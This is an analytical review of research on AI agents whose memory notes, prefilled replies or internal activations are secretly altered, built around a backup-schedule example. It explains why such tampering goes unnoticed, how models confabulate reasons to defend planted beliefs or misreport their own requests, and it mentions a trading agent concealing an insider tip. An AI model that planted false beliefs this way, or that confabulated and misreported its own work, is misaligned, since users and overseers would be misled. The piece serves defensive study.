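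Whether a model sticks with an answer also depends on who it thinks wrote it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model tended to stick with an earlier answer when it could see that answer, but this tendency largely vanished when the researchers said the answer came from a different model. If someone alters a model's reply and leaves it under the model's own name, the model may therefore be more likely to stick with it than if the same words came from another source.

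### Altered words in a model's own reply

Many systems let developers prefill a model's replies, which means writing the opening of a reply for the model to continue, or adding a whole earlier reply that the model never gave. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used prefilling in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* to test whether models recognise that they did not write the inserted text.

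They started from 1,527 harmless questions of taste, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept only those that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. Then they inserted text arguing for the opposite preference into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn of the conversation. Finally, they asked the model whether any of its previous words had come from somebody else.

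Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9 and 35 per cent of these alterations, depending on where the text went, and raised no false alarms on replies it had really written. With the most helpful prompting, it flagged 95 per cent of the alterations to its reasoning. Warning models in advance also improved detection but caused more false alarms.

Without a question to prompt them, the models almost never said anything. Wang and colleagues replaced single replies in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models simply to continue. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked that a reply wasn't theirs. When the researchers asked directly about the same conversations, several models did much better than chance. Opus 4.6 came out best, with a score of 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. (The score is the chance that the model rates a randomly picked altered reply as more suspicious than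 a randomly picked original.)

The models seem to have relied on fairly superficial clues. Claude models flagged inserted reasoning much more often after a different model had rephrased it, so they were probably reacting to style. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had accidentally left hidden formatting tags in the messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a sign of tampering, and detection rates changed substantially once the researchers removed them. Some models were more likely to claim a programming session as their own if it had succeeded. Opus 4.6 disowned almost every session, including most of its own successful ones. None of these clues would help a model detect the edit to the backup note, which replaces one ordinary word with another and leaves the style and formatting unchanged.

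Models that reason before answering aren't much better at noticing changes to their own reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026), researchers altered the first half of a model's reasoning in half of the cases and had the model finish it. The models' accuracy at telling altered from unaltered reasoning was usually only a little above chance and sometimes below it, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant.

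Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, tampered with the replies of 19 open models as they answered 100 simple factual questions. Each time a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model had to continue from there. A panel of three language models then judged the replies.

The text became incoherent or repetitive, or kept returning to the odd word, in 62 to 97 per cent of replies, depending on the model. Between 1 and 46 per cent of replies noted that a word was out of place, and fewer than 0.1 per cent mentioned that something had replaced a word. Gemma 4 31B wrote "Canoeberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, then corrected it to Canberra without further comment. Other models attributed the odd word to a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake in the user's question.

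Cetoli also measured how predictable the models found their own text after each swap. The surprisal of a token $x_t$ is

$$s_t = -\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave the token in view of everything before it. An expected word has a surprisal near zero, and an unexpected one has a high surprisal. Cetoli left out the swapped word itself, averaged the surprisal of the next eight tokens, and compared it with the average for an untouched answer to the same question. It rose in all 19 models. The table shows five of them.

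| Model | Replies that remark on an odd word | Replies that report a substitution | Rise in surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 13% | 0.0% | 0.54 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3% | 0.0% | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 0.0% | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46% | 1.3% | 0.18 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 1% | 0.0% | 0.06 |

A rise of 0.54 means the typical probability of the following tokens fell by about 42 per cent, and a rise of 0.06 means it fell by about 6 per cent. The models whose predictions were most disturbed by the swaps were not the ones that remarked on the swaps most often.

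Cetoli concludes that every model registers the interference internally and almost none can say what happened. The first claim is a bit too strong if "registers the interference" means more than "finds the text odd". A stray "scarf" would make the next words harder to predict even if the model had written it itself. Expecting a model to infer a substitution is also demanding when a typo would explain the same word. The benchmark replaces only one word and includes no frontier models, and several of its models ran in compressed form. "Scarf" is also an easy case. Replacing "nightly" with "weekly" in a sentence about backups would probably cause a much smaller disturbance, because both words fit equally well.

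### Signals in the activations that the answer leaves out

The surprisal results raise the possibility that a model has information about a change but doesn't mention it. To check, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, or alter them and see what the model reports. Introspection is the ability to report correctly on one's own internal state.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, combined prefilling with a change to the model's activations. Claude models read a sentence and had to name the word that came to mind. Lindsey replaced their answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked in the next message whether they had meant to say it. The models usually said, correctly, that it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but added the activation pattern for "bread" while the models processed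 the original sentence, before the word appeared. This time, the models often accepted "bread" as their own choice and gave an explanation for it.

The text was identical in both versions, so the difference in replies must have come from the activations. Adding the pattern for another word didn't have the same effect, and neither did adding the pattern for "bread" after the answer instead of before it. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 seem to check, at least some of the time, whether a word fits what they were internally prepared to say. This experiment is the best evidence that a model can notice a change to its own words by some means other than rereading them. It also shows that a false record of an intention can mislead the check.

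The activations can also carry a trace that doesn't affect what the model reports. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how widely models spread probability over possible next tokens. The spread was three to four times smaller when a model continued its own text than when it read other text. Each of five large chat models had the narrowest spread on its own answers, even compared with other models' answers to the same questions. Very small models showed almost no such difference.

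But when G. and Lindsey asked Llama 3.1 70B outright whether someone had prefilled its answer, it reached its verdict in another way. For example, they asked the model to think of a food and started its answer with "Haggis is". The model correctly reported a prefill. Then they replaced its stored activations for the question with those for a question about haggis, and the model no longer reported one. This worked even when they made the replacement after the model had finished the answer, just before it gave its verdict. So the model evidently compares the answer with its earlier intention only when it has to report whether the answer was prefilled. This would help to explain why models in Wang and colleagues' tests could often flag a foreign reply when asked but hardly ever did so otherwise.

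Other experiments leave the text alone and test whether a model notices a change to its activations. The researchers find a pattern $v_c$ that stands for a concept $c$ and add it at some layer $\ell$ of the network:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v_c$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the original activations and $\alpha$ for the strength of the addition. The researchers tell the model that they may inject a "thought" and ask whether it detects one. In Lindsey's tests, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time under the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect one.

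A low detection rate can partly reflect how researchers ask the question. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, during an early part of the conversation, then stopped the injection and asked the model about it. With a plain question, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3 per cent after an injection and 0.2 per cent without one. When the prompt also contained a text on how a model could in principle access its earlier states, these probabilities rose to 39.9 and 0.8 per cent. The model's internal activations help explain the difference. Around layers 58 to 62 of 64, they pointed strongly towards "yes" after an injection, but this signal faded in the last two or three layers.

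The same encouraging text cut Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on the task from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, so such text does not reliably reveal a model's hidden knowledge. For Qwen, a vaguely worded question combined with meaningless filler text worked better than the accurate explanation. Injections also changed the model's answers to some unrelated questions that it often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points.

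Models also detect that something has changed more easily than they identify what changed. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two very large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of its coherent answers, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent at any layer. Its wrong guesses were "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time, regardless of the concept injected. "Apple" was also the most common wrong guess from Llama 3.1 405B.

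Some of these reports come only from a tendency to say yes. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to report an injection in a different model as in itself. Even at a layer where Qwen did distinguish itself from other models, it claimed 29 per cent of the time to feel as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald think it really can detect that something unusual has happened, but nothing more specific.

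*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces this signal in another open model, Gemma 3 27B, and finds that noticing an injection and naming what was injected rely on largely separate parts of the network. Some internal features promote a default answer of "no", and an injection has to suppress them before the model will report it. Disabling the activation pattern behind the model's refusals raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from zero to 7.3 per cent. In tests of a model at several stages of training, reliable detection appeared only after training on preferred and rejected answers, so it doesn't come automatically with learning to predict text.

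In a critique that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues discuss, Singh and colleagues found that models that detected injections couldn't reliably tell them from matching changes to the input text. The models may therefore have a general sense that something is unusual, but no special view of their own workings. For a contaminated belief, that distinction matters less than the failure to identify what changed. An agent that senses an anomaly but guesses "apple" is far from being able to report that its backup schedule used to be nightly. All of these experiments also add a foreign concept to the activations, a much cruder change than swapping one plausible fact for another.

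A small experiment with the open model Qwen3-8B comes closer to the case of a false note. It tested whether the model's activations show a conflict between a set of rules and a planted memory record in the prompt. In the first version, a program could identify the conflicting cases from the records alone, so success with the activations would not have answered this question. In the second version, which the researcher registered publicly before running it, the record stayed the same and the rule was reversed. A decoder, a simple program that reads the activations, then identified the conflicting case with an accuracy of 0.854, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

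A control test limits what this means. The researcher left the relevant rule alone and changed a line in an unrelated one. If the decoder had been picking up only the conflict in question, its accuracy should have dropped to 0.5, but it was 0.615, so some of what it picked up was not specific to that conflict. Accuracy was between 0.917 and 1.000 for six of the eight rules, but only 0.583 for the two on which the record also couldn't shift the model's answers. The researcher found this pattern only afterwards, with one small model and eight rules. The decoder's success shows that the information can be decoded, but the model itself may not use it.

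### What "no signal" can mean

When someone reports no sign of the change, they may mean no sign in the model's answer, in the text it had received, or in its activations, and these are very different findings.

A model's failure to mention a change is the easiest evidence to establish, but it is the least informative about whether the model noticed. Wang and colleagues' models mostly didn't mention replies they hadn't written, though they could have flagged them if asked, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B denied injections that were clearly detectable in its middle layers. A model can even deny what is written in its prompt. In August 2026, an assistant with external memory told its user that it hadn't known about a course she had completed and that it had no memory of earlier conversations, even though its prompt contained a sentence she had written about the course six days earlier. She searched 88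 logged calls that contained memories and found only this one denial, though her search may have missed others.

Whether the text contains a sign of the change depends on what else the agent has retrieved. Wu's models always had one, even if it was only a letter. If the server assistant's prompt includes the edited line "backups run weekly" and an older note that a disk failure destroys at most one day's work, the two lines conflict. A careful model could point this out, although it couldn't tell from the conflict alone which line was wrong. If the system retrieves only the edited line, neither the model nor a person who read the whole prompt would find anything suspicious.

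The activations might seem to offer a way round this, but they depend on the same text. Take two assistants with the same weights. One has had "weekly" in its notes from the start, and the other had "nightly" until somebody edited the file last night. Both begin a new session this morning and receive the same prompt. If $h_\theta(p)$ stands for all the activations that a model with weights $\theta$ computes from a prompt $p$, then

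$$p_{\text{edited}} = p_{\text{unedited}} \quad \Rightarrow \quad h_\theta(p_{\text{edited}}) = h_\theta(p_{\text{unedited}})$$

apart from tiny rounding differences. This is the reasoning that *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* applies to the secret choice. No question to the model could tell the two assistants apart, and no decoder could either. An unlikely claim, such as a backup every nine seconds, might cause some internal surprise, but it would cause the same surprise in an assistant whose notes had always said so. (A change to the weights is another matter, since it alters the model that computes the activations.)

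In the experiments where a model noticed something, it still had access to the evidence. Lindsey's models had processed the sentence before the foreign word appeared, and the activations from that moment were available when the models were questioned. The server assistant has no activations from yesterday, so even perfect introspection would find only "weekly". To notice the edit, the assistant would have to request the earlier version of the note, if the memory service still has it.

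## Why does an agent argue so fluently for a belief that was put there?

An assistant that can't tell its note has changed won't mention the change. But the assistant in the backup example also gave good reasons for weekly copies, though the file contained none.

It didn't need them there. Let $q$ be the employee's question, $m$ the notes in the prompt and $\theta$ the model's weights. The model draws its answer $a$ from the distribution

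$$P(a \mid q, m, \theta)$$

The edit replaces $m$ ("backups run nightly") with $m'$ ("backups run weekly"), and from then on the model samples its answer from $P(a \mid q, m', \theta)$. The old note can affect the answer only if the prompt contains a record of it, such as a line reading "schedule changed from nightly on 3 May".

If the employee asks for reasons $r$ as well, the model writes them after the answer. The probability of the two together is

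$$P(a, r \mid q, m', \theta) = P(a \mid q, m', \theta)\, P(r \mid a, q, m', \theta)$$

The first factor makes "weekly" likely because the word is in the note. The second makes likely the reasons that usually go with such an answer, such as that the files change slowly or that fewer copies are easier to check. These reasons come from the weights, which were trained on plenty of advice about backups. Neither factor includes the company's actual reasons for its schedule.

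On the day before the edit, the assistant's argument that nightly copies limit any loss to one day's work also came from general knowledge, unless an employee had explained the company's reasons and the system had stored them. The assistant argues equally well for both schedules because it builds both arguments in the same way. An employee who finds the argument for weekly copies convincing has learned that a weekly schedule can be sensible, but almost nothing about whether the company has one.

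People also answer from the present state of their brains. But a person who has looked after nightly backups for a year remembers the alerts, the conversations and perhaps a morning when a copy failed. Someone who wanted to change what that person believes about the backups would have to deal with all those memories. The agent has only what its memory system wrote down, which may be a single line.

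Even the conversation so far is text that a program supplies. As Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains, the company's interface for developers is stateless by default: the program sends the full conversation with every request. (An option in beta testing lets Anthropic's servers keep the conversation for a short time, so that the program sends only new messages.)

Asking the assistant why it said "weekly" doesn't solve this problem. As *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* points out, a follow-up question adds to the text and so puts the model in a new internal state. The model generates its explanation from that new state, which already includes the answer it is explaining. The explanation may happen to be right, but the model didn't prepare it when it gave the answer.

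### When the weights contradict the note

A note doesn't always win, because the weights may hold knowledge that contradicts it. For a yes-or-no question, this is easiest to write in log-odds:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(a \mid q, m', \theta) = b + d$$

Here $b$ is the model's leaning without the note and $d$ is the push from the note. Suppose the model leans slightly against weekly backups ($b = -1$, a probability of 27 per cent) and the note pushes by 5. The probability of "weekly" rises to 98 per cent. If a note with the same push named Lyon as the capital of France, $b$ might be −12, and the probability of "Lyon" would be only about 0.1 per cent.

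These numbers are invented, but a small experiment with planted records in Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern. In its exploratory part, the planted record shifted the model toward the record's answer in 273 of 300 items. It reversed the answer only when this shift was larger than the model's initial preference for the other answer. Private facts, such as one company's backup schedule, are therefore probably among the easiest beliefs to replace, because the weights contain little information that could counter the planted record.

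### Explanations that follow the recorded choice

The secret-choice experiments asked two open models (Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B) to pick one of ten numbered options without writing it down, and also tested their explanations. In one version, random sampling picked an option and the program left it in the transcript. The models' later answers favoured that option in about 99 per cent of cases. When asked why they had chosen it, the models explained the option in the transcript, although another random draw would have given them a different one to explain.

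In a control condition, the prompt stated that the model had chosen option 8 because 8 is even. When asked, the models repeated this reason, although they had made no such choice. According to *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, a later explanation may therefore be a confabulation, a false account given without awareness that it is false. The scoring was fairly crude, since a program checked which option each explanation named and didn't judge how good the reasons were.

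The control suggests that adding a reason to the backup note would help modestly. If the note read "backups run nightly because the owner accepts losing one day's orders", the assistant could report the company's reason instead of making one up. But it would report a false reason in the note just as readily.

Something similar happened outside a laboratory, to the assistant that denied knowing about its user's course in August 2026. On the morning of the same day, a logging component the user had built falsely recorded that the assistant had refused something. The assistant treated the record as its own memory and added details to it, and the user corrected the record that afternoon. This is a single case, reported by the person who built the system, and it doesn't show how often this happens.

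### Beliefs written into the prompt

The secret choices were arbitrary numbers, so nobody could argue against them. *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (Bilgin, Sami and colleagues, 2025) had agents defend inserted beliefs in debates. Each agent's prompt contained a "belief box", a list of statements with strengths from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The debates covered 46 professional ethics cases, such as whether an insurance agent who sells a policy is engaging in bad-faith misconduct. One agent had four rounds to talk another out of its belief, and the researchers measured how strongly the second agent still rated that belief.

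In all three models tested, agents were more persuasive when their box listed the position they were defending with a strength of 5 rather than 1. When the box held the opposite position, a stronger entry made agents less persuasive in two of the models but slightly more persuasive in Phi-4. So a line of text and a number can change how well an agent argues. It is less clear whether an inserted belief makes an agent more persuasive than an empty box does, because agents with an empty box did worse than those with weak entries in Llama 3.3 but better in Phi-4.

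How firmly an agent held an inserted belief depended heavily on the model. In another test, Bilgin and colleagues gave one agent the better-supported position and had one to four other agents argue against it. They instructed every agent to be very open-minded. The Phi-4 agent gave up its belief in 31 to 47 per cent of debates, the Llama 3.3 agent in 8 to 15 per cent, and the GPT-4o mini agent in fewer than 1 per cent. Changing the instruction about open-mindedness also changed how often agents gave up their beliefs. A stubborn defence is therefore weak evidence that a belief is well founded. These models are small or older, and the results may not hold for current ones.

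How well a model argues depends partly on the position it defends. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) measured models' views on subjective questions before having them debate. The models were more persuasive when they defended a position that matched their earlier view, but their arguments against that view received higher quality ratings in direct comparisons. So a model may be less persuasive when it defends a planted belief that goes against its training, but its arguments won't necessarily look worse. This difference may not apply to a detail like one company's backup schedule, since a model is unlikely to have much of an earlier view on it.

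### Models that misreport their own request

Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, produced a more extreme version of the problem by changing a model's activations while it processed a short request. The prompt's wording stayed the same, but the model responded as if the request were about something else. In a typical case, the prompt asked for a haiku about a cellphone, and the edit replaced the cellphone with a quark.

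Ou tested six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, all trained to reason in writing before they answer. When asked to repeat their request word for word, the models named the substituted topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. For the four models whose finished haikus could be scored, 95 of 96 haikus were about the substituted topic. The reasoning before the haikus was coherent and didn't mention the real topic.

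Ou then added warnings to the prompt: a statement that something was wrong, with no details; an instruction to reread the request and check its subject; and a statement of the real topic. The table shows what the four models wrote about.

| Warning in the prompt | Substituted topic only | Both topics | Real topic only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Something is off | 80% | 10% | 4% | 5% |
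| Reread the request | 77% | 13% | 4% | 6% |
| The real topic by name | 92% | 5% | 3% | 0% |

The warnings had some effect, since up to 13 per cent of the haikus now combined the two topics. But the models dropped the substituted topic in at most 4 per cent of cases, and naming the real topic worked no better than a vague hint.

The warned models faced a contradiction, and some resolved it by making up a story about the user. In one case, the user asked for a haiku about a quark and the edit replaced the quark with an antibiotic. The model reasoned that the user had first asked for a quark and then corrected themselves. Ou examined 72 warned reasoning traces from one model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and found such stories in 29 per cent. They appeared in 8 per cent of traces after the vague warning, 33 per cent after the instruction to reread and 46 per cent after the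 warning that named the topic. The other 71 per cent of traces asserted the substituted topic without such a story. The two groups are not always easy to tell apart. When Ou classified 24 of the traces by hand, 21 matched the automatic labels.

If the text points to a quark and the model's internal state points to an antibiotic, a story about the user making a correction is a plausible explanation. Users often change their minds or mistype a word, so training text must contain many examples of this, but hardly any of someone altering a model's activations in the middle of a request. Ou suggests that training models to be helpful also encourages such charitable explanations, but didn't test this.

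Questioning the model afterwards helped only when the question was specific. In single examples with the same model, Ou used the edit to insert an instruction, such as to write in French or reply with a sonnet. When asked whether it was sure about the request, the model stood by the inserted instruction. It changed its answer when the user restated the actual request, but its reasoning was that the user had changed their mind.

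### How far the result applies to stored notes

Changing a model's activations requires direct access to the running model, whereas anyone who can open the file can edit a note. Inserted text also affects the model differently from changed activations. In a control test with the same 7-billion-parameter model, Ou left the activations alone and put the wrong topic in the request as ordinary text. When a warning named the intended topic, the model switched to it in six of eight cases. With the two vaguer warnings, it wrote about the wrong topic, which is reasonable because nothing in the prompt named another one.

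A false note is ordinary text, so the control is the better comparison. It suggests that an assistant with "weekly" in its notes would often accept a clear statement that backups run nightly. So the 4 per cent figure doesn't show how often a warning would correct an agent's notes. Six out of eight isn't a good estimate either, because it comes from one small model writing poems.

It is also unclear whether stronger models would behave the same way. Ou didn't test any frontier models, and a small model without reasoning training showed the effect only weakly. Lindsey's Claude models sometimes noticed a concept that researchers had injected. Ou explains the difference by arguing that those experiments added a foreign concept to an otherwise intact input, while Ou's edit overwrote the model's representation of the request and left it nothing to compare the foreign topic with. This explanation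 fits the runs without a warning well, but it fits less well when the prompt named the real topic in readable words, because the model then had something to compare the foreign topic with. The two studies also used very different models, which may explain part of the difference.

### Belief, misreading, obedience or role-play

The word "belief" may be too strong for what Ou's models had, because the edit may only have made them misread the request, and they then accurately reported what they had read. Ou tested this by confining the edit to a neutral instruction at the end of the prompt, leaving the request and the warning unchanged. The 7-billion-parameter model still named the wrong topic in seven of eight cases. Its attention to the real topic (how much it draws on those earlier words) was also two to three times the usual level. When Ou blocked this extra attention, the model kept writing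 about the substituted topic.

So the model did process the real topic, but this didn't affect its answer. That is evidence against a simple misreading, but it doesn't establish a belief, because an unusually strong internal signal for "quark" could have overridden everything else. Misreading can't explain the backup example, where the assistant correctly reads a false note.

Obedience is a more plausible explanation there, since the operator has told the assistant to use its notes. Similarly, the belief-box agents argued for the statements in their prompts because the prompts described those statements as their beliefs. If obedience is the whole explanation, the assistant should drop the false schedule as soon as it has a better source or a clearer instruction. Much of the evidence fits this. Kwon's agents followed the staff directory when it contradicted their notes, and Ou's control model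 usually accepted the correction. But the much older GPT-3.5 agent that Dixit and colleagues studied kept following its wrong notes despite correct instructions.

The model could also be playing a part. The prompt describes an assistant at a company with weekly backups, and the model may be writing what such an assistant would say. Lampinen, Li and colleagues looked for signs of this in the activations of Gemma 3 27B (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, 2026). They first found a pattern that separated true from false answers to general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Then they fed the model a conversation in which an AI comes to describe itself as conscious. The pattern stayed roughly the same for general science questions. It reversed for questions related to the conversation, such as whether the model has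 subjective experiences, so answers previously classified as false were now classified as true.

Lampinen and colleagues took the conversation from earlier research with another model, so replaying words the model hadn't produced was enough, which fits the formula at the start of this section. But a science-fiction story that the prompt clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect. The researchers think their results are consistent with the model taking on a role that the conversation suggests. Notes from a memory system aren't labelled as fiction, so they may work more like the conversation than the story. It is unknown whether the pattern would also reverse for a dull fact such as a backup schedule.

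These findings make it hard to separate a belief from a role by looking inside the model, because the internal marker of truth can change along with the role. Instructions don't separate the two cleanly either. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* describes a test in which a model played a trading agent that had received an insider tip. The prompt said the agent's profits were fictional and gave the model a separate score of its own. The score shifted the model's preference for concealing the tip by about 6 percentage points in Gemma and 11 in Qwen, compared with 1 and 3 for the profits. The comparison was exploratory, and the two incentives weren't of equal size.

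It makes little difference to the employee whether the assistant is obeying its notes or playing a part. By the behavioural definition, the assistant believes that backups run weekly if it answers and plans as if they do. But a new instruction should be what stops an assistant that is obeying its notes, while a change of scene should stop one that is playing a part. If evidence alone is enough to change its answers and plans, "belief" is a good description.

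### Whether arguing entrenches a false belief

When people defend an opinion they never held, it can change what they think later. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues ran a political version of the choice-blindness test with 140 participants and repeated it with another 232 (*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, 2018). Participants marked their opinions on 12 statements about Swedish politics, such as whether the state should take over schools from local councils. The software secretly moved two of their answers to the opposite side of the scale. An experimenter then went through the answers with them, asking half of them only to read out each position and the rest to give reasons for it as well.

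People accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. When they gave their opinions again a few minutes later, their views had moved about 20 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale towards the altered answers they had accepted and read out, and about 30 millimetres if they had also given reasons. After a week, the shifts were still about 10 and 20 millimetres. Opinions barely changed where the software hadn't altered the answer.

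The effect of giving reasons is less certain than these figures suggest. They cover only the altered answers that people accepted. People who had to give reasons corrected more of the alterations than those who didn't (56 per cent against 46 per cent in the second experiment), so the accepted answers in the two groups may not be comparable. When the researchers included every altered answer, giving reasons made no statistically significant difference in either experiment, though the extra corrections would also have diluted any effect. People who talked for longer about an accepted answer didn't shift more, so the amount of argument doesn't seem to explain the change.

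Strandberg and colleagues think people work out their opinions partly from what they believe they have said before. A participant who accepts an altered answer then has an original opinion and a false record that conflict, and settles somewhere between them. The backup assistant has only the edited note, so it has no conflict to resolve.

Arguing can also shift a language model's later answers. In two experiments, GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, and its attitude towards him then moved towards the essay's position. The shift was larger when the prompt appeared to let the model choose which essay to write. Critics attribute the results to the text in the model's context window. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues dispute this and present new data, but stress that they don't consider the model sentient. Both the essay and the apparent choice are text,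 though, so even the larger shift doesn't require a lasting change in the model. If the weights stay fixed, a new conversation without that text should begin from the old attitude.

An agent with external memory can carry its argument into the next conversation. Suppose the system consolidates the exchange about backups and stores "backups run weekly because the files change slowly". The assistant made up that reason, but it is now part of $m'$. The next time an employee asks, the assistant can give it as the company's own reason, as the models in the secret-choice experiment repeated the reason given in their prompt.

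## Why does the agent's confidence stay the same?

If the employee asks how sure the assistant is that backups run weekly, it may well answer "95 per cent", as it would have about nightly backups a day earlier. The edit changed one word in the note, which still states the schedule without hedging. The assistant's confidence should fall only if something in the prompt or the weights counts against the claim, and often nothing does when the claim is a private fact about one company.

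Confidence figures are a poor way for an operator to find one changed note, even if earlier tests found them well calibrated, because calibration is a property of many answers together.

### What calibration can detect

Let $C$ be the confidence an agent states, and let $Y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The agent is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(Y = 1 \mid C = c) = c$$

for every level of confidence $c$ that it uses. To measure how far an agent falls short, researchers usually sort its $N$ answers into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

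$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of right answers in a group and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the group's average confidence.

Suppose the assistant answers 100 questions, each from a different note. It states 95 per cent confidence every time, and 95 answers are right, so the calibration error is zero. Then somebody picks ten notes at random and replaces them with falsehoods. When the assistant answers the questions again, it still states 95 per cent confidence every time, but all ten answers from the replaced notes are wrong. On average, 85.5 of the other 90 answers are right, so accuracy falls to about 85.5 per cent and the calibration error rises to about 0.095.

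Checking all 100 answers would show that something had gone wrong, but not which notes caused it. A smaller check might miss the problem. A random sample of 20 answers would contain about three errors instead of one, but the original notes would also produce three or more errors in about 5 per cent of such samples. If only one note has changed, as in the backup example, the expected number of right answers falls from 95 to about 94, which nobody would take for tampering. Somebody also has to look at the server to score "weekly" as wrong, and after that they no longer need the confidence figure.

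Choosing which answers to check requires a different property, called discrimination. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with a tie counting as half. In the example, every answer has the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5 both before and after the edits, the same as guessing. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found a similar result in a model that runs on users' own devices. The model's stated confidence averaged about 99 per cent, and its AUROC was 0.471.

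Even a well-calibrated confidence score can mislead someone reading a single answer, because it is accurate only on average. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that users may trust such a precise number too much. Its tests also left out claims whose truth changes over time, which include claims about a backup schedule.

### What a stated figure reflects

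A model generates its stated confidence as text, like the rest of its answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they express it.

That is probably too broad, because stated confidence carries some information. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) examined what kind of information it carries. Four models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

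The models' numerical confidence ratings separated right from wrong answers only weakly, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.68. The ratings were better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer, with AUROCs typically 0.20 higher. The probabilities the models gave to the answer options separated right from wrong answers better than the ratings did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, but they did not consistently predict the later decision better than they predicted correctness. In four models that reason before answering, stated confidence also followed the later decision more closely than it followed correctness. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to commit to its answer. This readiness is somewhat related to correctness, since the models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones.

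The edited note in the assistant's prompt gives it every reason to commit to "weekly". Word probabilities did better in Kumaran's tests, but the models in those tests had no false note to read. Here, the probabilities would depend on the edited note too.

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) notes that some training for reasoning harms calibration because it uses an all-or-nothing reward, which is the same for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer. Operators also can't count on a bad result to lower a model's confidence. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which chatbots tended, if anything, to become more overconfident after doing a task, even when they had done badly.

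The surrounding text also affects a model's confidence. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) had a model rate its confidence in the same partial solutions with and without additional context, and the ratings were higher on average with the additional context.

### Consistent answers that give way

Checking whether the agent gives the same answer repeatedly is no better at exposing the edited note. MIT's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* points out that this consistency measures the model's confidence in itself, and that a model can be confidently wrong.

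Agreement among a model's repeated answers is also a poor guide to whether it will keep a true belief. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that the open model Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. Adding misleading context to the prompt cut its accuracy from 100 to 33.8 per cent. One question asked which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. The model always correctly named Marcelo Viana until the researchers added to the prompt that six other AI agents had answered Jacob Palis.

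Xu and colleagues suspected that a fact is more secure if the model also knows the facts around it. Their measure, Neighbor-Consistency Belief, combines the two:

$$S = \hat p(a^* \mid q^*) \prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat p(a_i \mid q_i)^{1/m}$$

The first term is how often the model answers the main question $q^*$ correctly. The product is the geometric mean of its success rates on $m$ related questions, about eight for each fact in their data. If a model always gives the correct answer, Viana, and answers four related questions correctly 100, 100, 90 and 40 per cent of the time, it scores about 0.77. A model that always fails even one related question scores zero, which seems harsh.

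The researchers then tested four models on facts that each model had answered with perfect consistency. Other agents in the prompt either gave a wrong answer or made true remarks about the wrong person. The table shows how far accuracy fell for the 35 per cent of facts with the lowest scores and the 35 per cent with the highest.

| Model | Fall for low-scoring facts | Fall for high-scoring facts |
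|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.8% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 22.6% | 11.3% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 28.3% | 18.7% |

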